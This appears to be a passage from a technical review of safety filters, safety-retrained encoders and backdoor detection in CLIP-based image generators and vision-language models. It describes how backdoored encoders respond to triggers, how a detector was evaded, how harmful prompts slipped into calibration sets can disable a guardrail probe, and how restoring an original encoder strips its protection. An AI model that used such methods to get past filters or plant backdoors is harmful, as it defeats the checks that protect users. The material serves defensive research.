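The filter relies on CLIP's two encoders giving matching pictures and texts similar vectors. A developer who installed a different image encoder would therefore need new concept vectors and thresholds. According to *DiffGuard* (2024), the filter's publishers supplied the 17 concept vectors without naming the concepts, so the developer would first have to work out what the filter was meant to block.

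According to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Q16, another CLIP-based filter, compares a picture with a set of stored vectors, one of which represents safe content, and picks the most similar. Q16 has no thresholds like those in the Stable Diffusion filter. If a changed encoder lowered every similarity by 0.05, Q16's answers would stay the same, but the Stable Diffusion filter would miss more unsafe pictures. A rotation of the encoder's vectors could cause errors in both filters. Researchers also use Q16 to count the unsafe pictures that a generator produces, so an error in its encoder could make a safety method look better or worse than it is.

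### Classifiers on text embeddings

A filter can also check the prompt before the generator produces an image. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this using the embedding from the image generator's own text encoder. CLIP adds a special token at the end of each prompt, and that token's vector summarises the text before it. A small three-layer neural network uses this vector to classify the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the prompt is unsafe, SafeGuider searches for a modified version that has a safe embedding and keeps as much of the harmless meaning as possible.

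Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider against prompts that replace forbidden words with euphemisms and prompts that contain odd strings of symbols. The euphemistic prompts got past the filter 1.3% to 5.5% of the time, and the prompts with odd strings at most 1.1% of the time. For commercial text filters, the rates ranged from 2% to 99%. SafeGuider's advantage makes sense because a strange string that makes the generator draw something unsafe has to affect the embedding, even if the text looks harmless.

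The small network has no stored concepts, but it learned its boundary from one encoder's vectors, so it too depends on that encoder.

### Fixed thresholds

A small change in an encoder can disable a filter even if the encoder still separates safe images from unsafe ones. In an invented example, a filter blocks images that score above 0.25. Unsafe images score 0.30 on average, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The share that the filter catches is

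Φ((mean - threshold) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Here that is Φ(0.05/0.03) = Φ(1.67), or about 95%. If a changed encoder lowers the average to 0.24, it becomes Φ(-0.01/0.03) = Φ(-0.33), or about 37%. The average moved by only 0.06, but the filter now misses 63% of unsafe images instead of 5%.

Suppose safe images originally scored 0.15 on average, with the same spread, and their scores also fall by 0.06. The gap between the two groups is still 0.15, and a new threshold of 0.19 would restore the original performance exactly. Until someone changes the threshold, false alarms fall from very few to practically none, so users have no reason to complain. If the scores rose by 0.06 instead, the filter would catch nearly all unsafe images but would also block about 9% of safe ones, and users would probably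 notice.

AUROC, a common measure of classifier performance, cannot detect this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so it stays the same when every score moves by the same amount.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports this pattern in real language model updates. The filter is a linear classifier that uses a language model's internal vectors to detect harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with its successor without changing the filter. The table gives five of the updates.

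| Update | False alarms, new rate divided by old | Harmful prompts caught, before | Harmful prompts caught, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
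| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |

In the first row, the rate of false alarms rose from about 1% to 15%. The second row shows a dangerous failure, in which the filter caught half as many harmful prompts as before although its AUROC had hardly changed. Across 18 tests, false alarms at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Dangerous failures were therefore much rarer in this sample than surges in false alarms. Some updates also changed how the model handles long texts or how the software formats a prompt, so the new weights may not explain the whole effect.

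Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine tests in the first group of updates, without any new labels. But this repair needs a trustworthy set of prompts. If the threshold is set so that 10 of 1,000 stored prompts (1%) score above it, ten high-scoring harmful prompts slipped into the set can take all ten places and push the threshold far too high. Shire and Kim found that the filter then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

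In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on text embeddings, then artificially disturbed the embeddings. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their errors had a confidence above 0.8. A developer who monitored only confidence could therefore miss the failure.

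The experiment is weaker evidence than Shire and Kim's because it includes no real updates. The disturbance was also much larger than the turn of about one degree that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 numbers has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because the addition should move all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged.

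### When a filter and a generator share an encoder

Builders often use several filters so that one can catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 5% of unsafe images and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both. A shared encoder can make the filters fail on the same images. In the invented example, the changed encoder makes one filter miss 63% of unsafe images. A second filter with its own encoder would still catch most of these, so about 3% of unsafe images would get past both. If the second filter used the same changed encoder and failed on the same images, 63% would get past both.

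The same can happen to a filter and the model it protects. A website might check uploaded pictures with a filter and then check them again with a vision-language model. If both use the encoder that Liu and Zhang altered, an unsafe picture with the trigger would get nearly the same vector as a picture of a cat. The filter would probably accept it, the language model would probably describe a cat, and visitors would then see the unsafe picture.

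An altered encoder has a different effect on a prompt filter such as SafeGuider, where sharing an encoder can help because the filter checks the same embedding that the generator uses to make the image. If the encoder gives a violent prompt the embedding of a harmless one, the filter accepts the prompt, but the generator produces a harmless image. If the encoder gives a harmless prompt the embedding of a violent one, the filter may catch it, while a separate filter that checks only the words would let it through.

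A change to a shared text encoder becomes dangerous when it affects the filter more than the generator. SafeGuider's classifier uses only the last token's vector, while the denoiser uses the vectors of all the tokens. A change could therefore cause the classifier to label unsafe prompts as safe, yet leave the denoiser enough information to draw them. Stable Diffusion's original image filter offers some protection because it checks the finished picture with CLIP's image encoder, whose weights are separate from the text encoder's.

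No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how changing one encoder affects both a filter and a generator that use it. The nearest evidence comes from Shire and Kim, whose filter depends on the same language model that answers the prompts. The Mistral update halved the share of harmful prompts that the filter caught, but Shire and Kim did not measure whether the updated model would have complied with the prompts the filter missed.

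In a study of compressed language models, one kind of pruning made a filter with a fixed threshold flag fewer prompts. A good AUROC for the filter also did not guarantee that the compressed model still refused harmful requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed classifier's score can fall during fine-tuning while the unwanted behaviour continues. The fine-tuning in that paper trained the model to lower the score, which makes this failure more likely than in an ordinary update.

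## Encoders changed to make systems safer

Developers can protect a system with the same technique that attackers use to plant backdoors. They train an encoder to give harmful inputs the embeddings of harmless ones, so a request for a violent picture produces a peaceful scene. In principle, every system that uses the original encoder could switch to the safer copy without retraining.

*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2024) was an early paper to argue that removing a concept from one text encoder might help more systems than removing it from one denoiser, because image generators used only a few different text encoders. The method uses four pictures of something, such as the Eiffel Tower, to adjust Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder so that the denoiser gets worse at reconstructing those pictures from a matching caption. This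 took less than ten seconds, and the generator then drew other towers instead of the Eiffel Tower. The method failed on "church", perhaps because such a broad concept occupies a large region of the embedding space.

### How ShieldCLIP is trained

In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) retrained both of CLIP's encoders to suppress many kinds of harmful content. They started with 195,000 captioned photographs from two public collections. For each caption, they picked a related concept from a list of 578 harmful ones and had a language model rewrite the caption to include it. An uncensored image generator then made a picture from the new caption. Each training example consists of a real photograph, its caption, the rewritten caption and the generated picture.

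Rewriting a caption doesn't always produce harmful content. A caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and a harmless caption about an operating room may produce a disturbing picture. The researchers therefore used automatic classifiers to label the generated captions and pictures separately.

| Generated caption | Generated picture | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
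| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

In about 39% of the pairs, one half is safe and the other is unsafe. The training for Safe-CLIP, an earlier encoder from the same group, treated everything generated as unsafe, so it also changed the vectors of harmless inputs.

ShieldCLIP trains one copy of CLIP through low-rank adapters and keeps a second copy frozen as a reference. In the formulas below, E₀ is the frozen encoder and E is the one in training, for text or images as appropriate. Training lowers each penalty, which raises the cosine similarity in its formula.

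- Safe content stays in place. For real photographs and captions, and for generated ones labelled safe, the penalty is -cos(E(x), E₀(x)).
- Unsafe content moves to its harmless counterpart. The penalty is -cos(E(unsafe x), E₀(safe x)), where the safe x is the real caption or photograph from the same quadruplet.
- In a mixed pair, only the unsafe half moves. A contrastive penalty, like the one used to train CLIP, also pulls it towards the frozen vector of the safe half. A caption about fraud would move towards the picture of the office, and the picture would stay where it was.
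- If both halves are unsafe, a contrastive penalty keeps them matched to each other while they move.

Training also uses contrastive penalties to keep real photographs matched with their captions. When Poppi and colleagues used only the cosine penalties, every unsafe picture submitted as a search query retrieved a harmful caption. Stable Diffusion's images also became far worse, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 80.3 instead of 17.8.

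### ShieldCLIP in image generators and LLaVA

Poppi and colleagues put the new text encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, and the new image encoder into a version of LLaVA, without retraining anything else. They tested the two image generators on I2P, about 4,700 real user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and on unsafe captions held out from their own dataset. They asked LLaVA to describe 1,000 unsafe photographs from each of three sources. The table gives the share of harmful pictures or captions.

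| System | Test | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P prompts | 38.1% | 21.8% | 3.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Own dataset | 25.4% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| SDXL | I2P prompts | 33.6% | 8.2% | 4.6% |
| SDXL | Own dataset | 33.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA | Nudity (NudeNet) | 58.6% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| LLaVA | Sexual content (web links) | 32.4% | 7.5% | 6.2% |
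| LLaVA | Broader unsafe content (SMID) | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The same two classifiers both labelled the training pictures and counted the harmful results from the generators, so the encoder might have learned to satisfy those classifiers in particular. To check this, the researchers counted again with LlavaGuard, a safety classifier not used in the training, and still found an improvement. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the rates of harmful results were 24.8% with the original encoder, 11.5% with Safe-CLIP and 1.8% with ShieldCLIP.

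Much of the advantage over Safe-CLIP comes from the new dataset. When Poppi and colleagues trained Safe-CLIP on it, still treating everything generated as unsafe, the I2P rate fell from 21.8% to 8.1%. Their own training method lowered it to 3.5%. The method might do better with more accurate labels, because people who checked 1,000 pairs agreed with only 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the picture labels.

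"One encoder for several systems" also needs qualification. The researchers trained separate versions for CLIP-L and the larger CLIP-G, and SDXL needs both. They chose an unusual version of LLaVA because its image encoder matched the one they had trained, while the standard version uses a 336-pixel CLIP that did not. Generators that use a language model instead of CLIP would also need new encoders.

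A more basic objection is that an encoder that hides harmful content is a poor choice for a system that has to recognise it, even if it suits one that should never produce it. In one example from the LLaVA results, a photograph shows a sink full of red liquid. With the original encoder, LLaVA's answer was that the liquid appeared to be blood and that someone might be injured. With either safety-trained encoder, its answer described a sink filled with water. This counts as a success in the test, but a moderator who relied on LLaVA to find pictures of injuries would miss the photograph.

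### What happens to harmless inputs

Making an encoder safer also changes its vectors for some harmless inputs. In Poppi and colleagues' tests, ShieldCLIP classified photographs of food with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the original CLIP and 74.8% for Safe-CLIP. On five other collections, ShieldCLIP lost at most 2.6 percentage points relative to the original CLIP, and on one it gained 3.3. Using ShieldCLIP in Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 14.7 to 17.8 and lowered the average similarity between pictures and prompts from 0.266 to 0.255.

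Developers can trade safety against quality by changing the penalty weights. A higher weight on keeping safe content in place reduced the distance to 15.1, but the share of harmful pictures on the researchers' own dataset rose from 1.0% to 3.3%.

Small changes in these scores can hide larger losses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested safety-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, a benchmark of 4,081 prompts and 25,829 specific questions about the generated pictures, such as how many vases a picture contains and what colour they are. A vision-language model answers the questions from the pictures.

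| Text encoder | Questions answered correctly (TIFA) | Fréchet Inception Distance | Unsafe pictures from prompts meant to elicit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1% | 33.4 | 38.1% |
| DES | 71.6% | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| SAGE | 75.4% | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES, another method of retraining the text encoder, scored better than the original on image quality, but its pictures matched the details of their prompts less often. On questions about food, the TIFA score fell from 84.1% to 71.1%.

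Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the way most such methods protect harmless prompts. Training keeps each prompt's vector close to its original but does not account for the distances between prompts. Suppose the vectors for "two dogs" and "three dogs" are 10 degrees apart, and training moves each 5 degrees towards the other. Each still has a high cosine similarity of 0.996 with its original, but the two vectors are now identical, so the denoiser gets no information about whether to draw two dogs or three.

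To measure this, the researchers calculated the spread of the embeddings, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. DES reduced the spread to 80% of the original. TIFA question categories whose embeddings contracted more also lost more accuracy (r = -0.86).

The researchers' own method, SAGE, provides stronger evidence than that correlation. It adds two penalties to DES, one for reducing the spread and one for changing how similar each prompt is to its 15 nearest neighbours. These penalties recovered most of the lost accuracy and hardly affected safety. But in Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lowered the TIFA score from 79.1% to 75.7%, and 12.2% of the prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures still succeeded.

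ShieldCLIP's own loss of performance is less certain, because Yousaf and colleagues did not test it. Poppi and colleagues cite their warning but rely on the broader scores. People who compared pictures for Poppi and colleagues rated ShieldCLIP's as more faithful to the prompt, but only against those from other safety methods. ShieldCLIP's contrastive penalties compare each input with others, which may help the encoder distinguish between prompts.

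The two groups also report different results for Safe-CLIP. Poppi and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Safe-CLIP a Fréchet Inception Distance of 15.7, less than half the 33.4 in the table. The two groups' figures for the original generator differ by only 2.5, so general test settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The groups may have used different versions of Safe-CLIP.

### Removing a concept from the encoder or the denoiser

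Some developers want to remove only a single concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. They can retrain the denoiser so that it no longer draws the concept, or change the text encoder so that the denoiser never receives a request for it.

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) introduced an encoder method called HiRM in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. Earlier research had traced many visual attributes to the first block of layers in CLIP's text encoder. The researchers first tried pushing that block's output in random directions whenever a prompt involved nudity. This removed almost all nudity, but the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts fell from 0.310 to 0.187, probably because many concepts share the same early features.

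HiRM also changes only the first block's weights, but chooses them for their effect on the encoder's final output. For a prompt with T tokens, the penalty is

loss = (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ - c·rₜ‖²

where hₜ is the final vector for token t, rₜ is a target vector and c scales the target. One version of HiRM uses random targets. Another uses the vectors of a broader concept, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". For nudity, the researchers construct a target by taking the vectors of a prompt that mentions it and subtracting the difference between otherwise identical prompts with and without the word "naked".

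In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) replace fixed targets with a second network, the discriminator. They wrote 50 prompts involving nudity, with a language model's help, and five safe alternatives to each. The discriminator learns to tell the unsafe prompts' token vectors from those of the safe prompts, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A further penalty keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on one A100 processor.

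They also prove a limit on the remaining risk:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + d/2

Risk is the probability that a picture contains nudity. Suppose a classifier flags prompts based on their embeddings. The quantity d/2 is the largest difference that any classifier in a sufficiently broad class can achieve between the share of unsafe prompts it flags and the share of safe ones. If the best such classifier flags 60% of the unsafe prompts and 55% of the safe ones, unsafe prompts produce nudity at most 5 percentage points more often than safe ones. This limit applies to the average over a given set of prompts, so an attacker could still find a single prompt that exceeds it.

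TEA has to change the vectors of all the words in a prompt. In "a nude woman in a forest", the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information about "nude". When Farashah and colleagues changed only the vectors for the words that named the concept, 28.3% of the prompts in one adversarial collection still produced nudity, compared with 1.2% when they changed the vectors for every word.

The table compares TEA with other methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three collections of prompts designed to get around safety measures. The last column shows how well the pictures made from ordinary prompts match those prompts.

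| Method | Part changed | Prompts that produced nudity | Match on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.6% | 31.5 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 32.6% | 30.6 |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 4.0% | 28.8 |
| GLoCE | Denoiser | 3.1% | 30.2 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 56.0% | 31.1 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 30.5 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 30.7 |

The best encoder methods did slightly better than the best denoiser methods, but Safe-CLIP did worse than all three denoiser methods. The method therefore matters more than which part it changes. The match score is also a broad measure that can miss lost details.

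Lee and colleagues found a clearer advantage in preserving other objects. After ESD removed an object from the denoiser, a classifier recognised other objects in only 56% of the pictures that should have contained them. With HiRM, it recognised them in 98%, and HiRM removed the target slightly more often than ESD did. SalUn also changes the denoiser, but it kept 96% of other objects recognisable, while removing the target less reliably.

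### Moving a changed encoder to another generator

Both groups put their changed encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training. Lee and colleagues replaced only CLIP-L, while Farashah and colleagues replaced both CLIP-L and T5-XXL with the encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table shows the share of prompts that produced nudity.

| Method | Encoders replaced | Prompt collection | Before | After |
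|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM | CLIP-L | Ring-A-Bell | 88.4% | 37.9% |
| HiRM | CLIP-L | MMA | 25.4% | 9.7% |
| TEA | CLIP-L and T5-XXL | Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% |
| TEA | CLIP-L and T5-XXL | MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% |

Some of the protection carries over to FLUX, but much of it is lost. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, HiRM had reduced the Ring-A-Bell rate to zero. In FLUX, the unchanged T5-XXL still passes on the whole prompt, but this can't fully explain the loss, because TEA changed both encoders and the rate was still high. The two studies used different versions of the prompt collections and different detection settings, so the table does not establish which method transfers better.

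Some of TEA's apparent failures were false alarms in which the detector flagged bare shoulders and midriffs on clothed people. LlavaGuard judges the whole picture, and the share it rated unsafe fell after the change from 46.8% to 16.5% for the Ring-A-Bell pictures and from 11.5% to 0.3% for the MMA pictures.

A builder who wants the best protection for FLUX may still prefer to retrain its denoiser. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, one such method, CA, reduced the Ring-A-Bell rate to 11.6%. Two other denoiser methods left rates of 41.1% and 65.3%, so a transferred encoder did better than some methods applied to FLUX itself.

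### Vision encoders that resist small changes to an image

An image can also be harmful because somebody has manipulated it to mislead a model. Liu and Zhang's optimised noise sometimes misled LLaVA even when its encoder was unaltered. Developers can train a vision encoder to resist such noise by repeatedly finding the small change to an image that misleads it most and correcting its response.

In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann and colleagues designed such training for encoders that go into existing vision-language models. For each image x, it searches for the small change δ that makes

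‖f'(x + δ) - f(x)‖²

as large as possible, then adjusts the new encoder f' to make it smaller. The original encoder f serves as the reference, so the new vectors remain in a form the language model already understands. The researchers put the encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining them. Both models became much harder to mislead but lost some accuracy on ordinary images.

Other methods train CLIP to classify manipulated images from a labelled collection. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, observe that this noticeably weakens CLIP's ability to recognise things outside its new training set. They suggest this happens because labelled categories are too unlike CLIP's original training data, and because matching pictures of many different dogs to the single phrase "a photo of a dog" discards detail.

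Their method, AdvFLYP, returns to the original kind of training, using a million pictures and captions from the web. It slightly changes all the pictures in a batch so that they match their captions as badly as possible, then trains the vision encoder to restore the match. Extra penalties limit how far the changed pictures' vectors move. Xing and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 14 classification datasets.

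An encoder that classifies images better may not improve a vision-language model's answers. AdvFLYP's penalties apply to the single vector that CLIP produces for a whole image, but LLaVA uses the vectors of individual patches from an earlier layer. These patch vectors could change even if the whole-image vector did not. A developer would need to test the vision-language model's answers with the new encoder in place, using both ordinary and manipulated images.

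Resistance to noise also does not make an encoder reject harmful content. It would help the system recognise a slightly altered violent photograph as violent, which is the opposite of what ShieldCLIP does.

### Putting the original encoder back

When a system's protection depends only on its encoder, restoring the original encoder removes all of that protection, because the rest of the system is unchanged. For example, 3.5% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ShieldCLIP generates from the I2P prompts are harmful. With the original encoder, that share would return to 38.1%.

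This is easy to do on purpose, because the original CLIP is public and fits without adjustment. It could also happen by accident if an update reloads the standard encoder. Ordinary pictures might look slightly better afterwards, so a developer who didn't check the encoder would have little reason to suspect it had changed.

Whether encoder-only protection holds depends on who controls the model files. Users of a hosted image generator can send prompts but can't replace its encoder, and Lee and colleagues intend HiRM for systems that a provider controls. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA against attackers who could read its weights to design better prompts, but excluded attackers who could change them. They also leave open whether someone could restore the removed concept by retraining the encoder on a few examples. If people download a generator and run it themselves, encoder-only protection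 will not stop a user who wants to remove it.

Developers can make removal harder by also changing the denoiser. Lee and colleagues combined HiRM with three denoiser methods in FLUX.1-dev. The table gives the share of Ring-A-Bell prompts that produced nudity.

| Denoiser method | With original CLIP | With HiRM's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 37.9% |
| ESD | 41.1% | 12.6% |
| EraseAnything | 29.5% | 3.2% |
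| CA | 11.6% | 3.2% |

The column for the original CLIP also shows how much protection would remain if someone restored that encoder. With CA, the rate would rise from 3.2% to 11.6%, instead of returning to 88.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 95 prompts, in which case 3.2% would be three pictures.

The combinations barely changed how well pictures matched ordinary prompts overall. However, when Lee and colleagues combined a different version of HiRM with SPEED, a denoiser method that had removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, the share of pictures in which other celebrities remained recognisable fell from 88.5% to 79.3%. Adding HiRM to CA also slightly increased nudity on the MMA prompts, from 3.2% to 4.4%.

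A determined user could restore the original denoiser too, if it is public. Training the denoiser without unsafe pictures would give such a user less unsafe capability to restore, but the denoisers that Friedrich and colleagues trained this way still produced some unsafe images.

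## Testing whether an encoder has been modified or replaced

A system can keep running normally after someone swaps its encoder, so a builder needs a way to check which encoder is in place. The available tests depend on what the tester can access. An engineer with the encoder's weights and a trusted copy of the original can compare the two directly. A customer who can only send prompts to a finished system has to infer any change from the system's answers.

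### Comparing weights with a trusted original

The tester starts by subtracting the original weights W from the suspect weights W' in each layer to get D = W' - W. If D is zero in every layer, the weights are identical, though comparing file hashes shows this faster. Otherwise, the tester can often tell from the pattern in D how someone changed the encoder.

- Merging a low-rank adapter into the weights adds the product of two thin matrices. If the adapter has rank 16 and the layer has 1,024 rows and columns, D contains about a million numbers, but every row is a mixture of the same 16 patterns.
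- Rounding to fewer bits moves each weight by at most half a rounding step, so D looks like noise with a sharp upper limit.
- Full fine-tuning usually shifts nearly every weight, with no such limit and no small set of patterns.

The pattern shows which technique was used but not why, since a low-rank adapter can improve images or plant a backdoor. The overall size of D is also a poor predictor of harm, as Xia found with fine-tuned copies of CLIP.

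A tester can learn more by comparing D with the changes that harmless training produces. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this for language models. It scores how unusual a suspect model's weight changes are and flags the model if its highest score exceeds the highest score from a set of clean models. The test caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's changes to a common size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoor.

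The results were less certain on Qwen, where the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold, which came from a single clean model. To use the method on an encoder, a tester would need several harmlessly fine-tuned copies of it, trained in ways similar to the suspect encoder.

### Choosing inputs for a drift test

A tester can find out what a weight change does by running the original and changed encoders on the same inputs and measuring drift, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The result depends heavily on which inputs the tester chooses. Chen and Zhu found the damage from their planted style by testing many prompts close to that style.

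They knew which style to examine, but a tester usually won't know what an attacker chose. The tester can instead list the concepts where a change would do the most harm, such as weapons, nudity or particular politicians. Chen and Zhu's design uses 120 prompts near a concept and 120 matched controls, so 50 concepts would need 12,000 prompts. This is practical for a text encoder because the test doesn't have to generate any images.

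The tester should look at the highest drift scores as well as the average, which can hide a few badly affected prompts. Running the same prompts through a harmlessly changed copy, such as one with rounded weights, can provide a baseline. The tester should then run the prompts with the highest scores through the whole system to see how much the output changes.

In Chen and Zhu's tests, prompts that contained the trigger drifted even more than prompts near the planted style. A tester with the original text encoder can therefore search for simple triggers by inserting single characters into a few prompts and ranking the results by drift. Unicode, the standard list of characters for computers, has roughly 160,000 entries, and trying each one could expose a trigger like the Cyrillic "o". This search quickly becomes impractical for longer triggers, because CLIP's vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens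 already gives 2.4 billion ordered pairs.

A tester who finds and suppresses the trigger should repeat the drift test. Chen and Zhu argue that existing repairs can disable the trigger while leaving the distortion around its target.

### Scanning for backdoors without the original

Without a trusted original, the tester can look for behaviour that a clean encoder should not have. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, an early scanner that does this for image encoders. A backdoored encoder gives nearly the same vector to any picture that contains the trigger. In one test, adding the trigger to 1,024 pictures raised the average cosine similarity between their vectors from 0.24 to 0.99. With a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

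DECREE searches for a trigger that has this effect, a technique called trigger inversion. It changes each picture x to

x' = (1 - m) · x + m · t

where t is a pattern of colours and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. The scanner adjusts m and t until the changed pictures have an average similarity of about 0.99, while keeping the mask as small as possible. A backdoored encoder needs only a small mask, because the attacker has already trained it to respond to a small pattern. A clean encoder needs a mask that covers much more of the picture. DECREE divides the mask's size by the largest size possible for an input and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1.

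Feng and colleagues tested DECREE, a backdoor detector, on 444 encoders. It caught 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. Each scan in their timing test took 15 to 20 seconds. All the backdoors in the study worked very reliably, so weaker ones may be harder to find.

Feng and colleagues also tested scanning the classifiers built on an encoder. They planted a backdoor that made triggered pictures resemble the digit one, then trained three classifiers on the encoder's output. Two older scanners found the backdoor in the digit classifier but missed it in the other two, which had no category for that digit. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, likewise recommends scanning encoders, not just the classifiers that use them.

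DECREE doesn't handle text triggers, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may miss triggers spread across the whole picture. They also tried to evade it by training a backdoored encoder to produce less similar outputs for triggered pictures. The scanner then needed a mask of 0.14, above its threshold, so it missed the backdoor. The evasion reduced the attack success rate on one task from 99.9% to 69.9%, a loss that some attackers might accept. Some altered encoders have passed earlier scanners, so a clean scan does not prove that an encoder is safe.

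*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) proposes that false alarms may come from accidental weaknesses in clean models that look like planted backdoors to a scanner. This is plausible because Liu and Zhang found noise that sometimes made LLaVA describe a false scene even with its original encoder.

A scanner can also miss a backdoor by examining the wrong component. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that freeze both CLIP encoders and train a small network between them. This network uses each image's vector to adjust the text prompts for the possible categories. An attacker can plant a backdoor in this network, making the complete classifier unsafe even though every test of the encoders' weights would correctly find them unchanged.

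Their scanner therefore works on the complete classifier. For each possible category, it searches for faint noise that makes the classifier assign 1,000 unrelated pictures to that category. It then scores the category by how often the noise works and how easily the search finds it, both signs of a backdoor. The scanner flags the model if one category's score is at least two standard deviations above the average. It was correct on 47 of 50 models.

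If a clean model's scores for 50 categories followed a normal distribution, the highest would exceed the threshold of two standard deviations about 68% of the time, and the scanner would wrongly flag the model. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored, if the tester has any. The scanner also needs the model's weights and a list of possible target categories. General-purpose chatbots and image generators have no such list.

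### Checking each image as it arrives

A builder who cannot rule out a backdoor can check images while the system is running. One method, *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, March 2026), divides an image into a grid of 256 squares and covers them one at a time, in random order, until three-quarters are covered. The encoder processes each version of the image.

An ordinary image's vector changes gradually as more of the picture is covered. A triggered image's vector hardly changes at first because the trigger dominates the encoder's response. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder starts to respond to the rest of the picture, and the vector changes abruptly. BackdoorIDS groups nearby vectors and flags the image if they form more than one group. The distance that counts as nearby depends on the spacing of the first five vectors.

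| Attack | Encoder | Triggered images caught | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet version | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The result in the last row is a large improvement on two older detectors, which caught 41% and 7% of the triggered images. The lower rate for Drupe is less worrying because about half of the images that BackdoorIDS missed did not activate the backdoor.

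The false alarms are a serious obstacle to ordinary use. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images and 10 contain a trigger. At the rates for LLaVA, the method would catch nearly all 10 but would also flag about 2,380 ordinary images. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the flagged images would contain a trigger. Huang and colleagues can reduce false alarms by changing the method's settings, but the method then misses more triggers. The check also adds about three seconds per image to the ten seconds LLaVA takes to answer.

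BackdoorIDS tests images, so it cannot show that an encoder has no backdoor before the encoder is used. If none of the tester's images contain the trigger, the method cannot reveal the backdoor.

### Identifying an encoder from its embeddings

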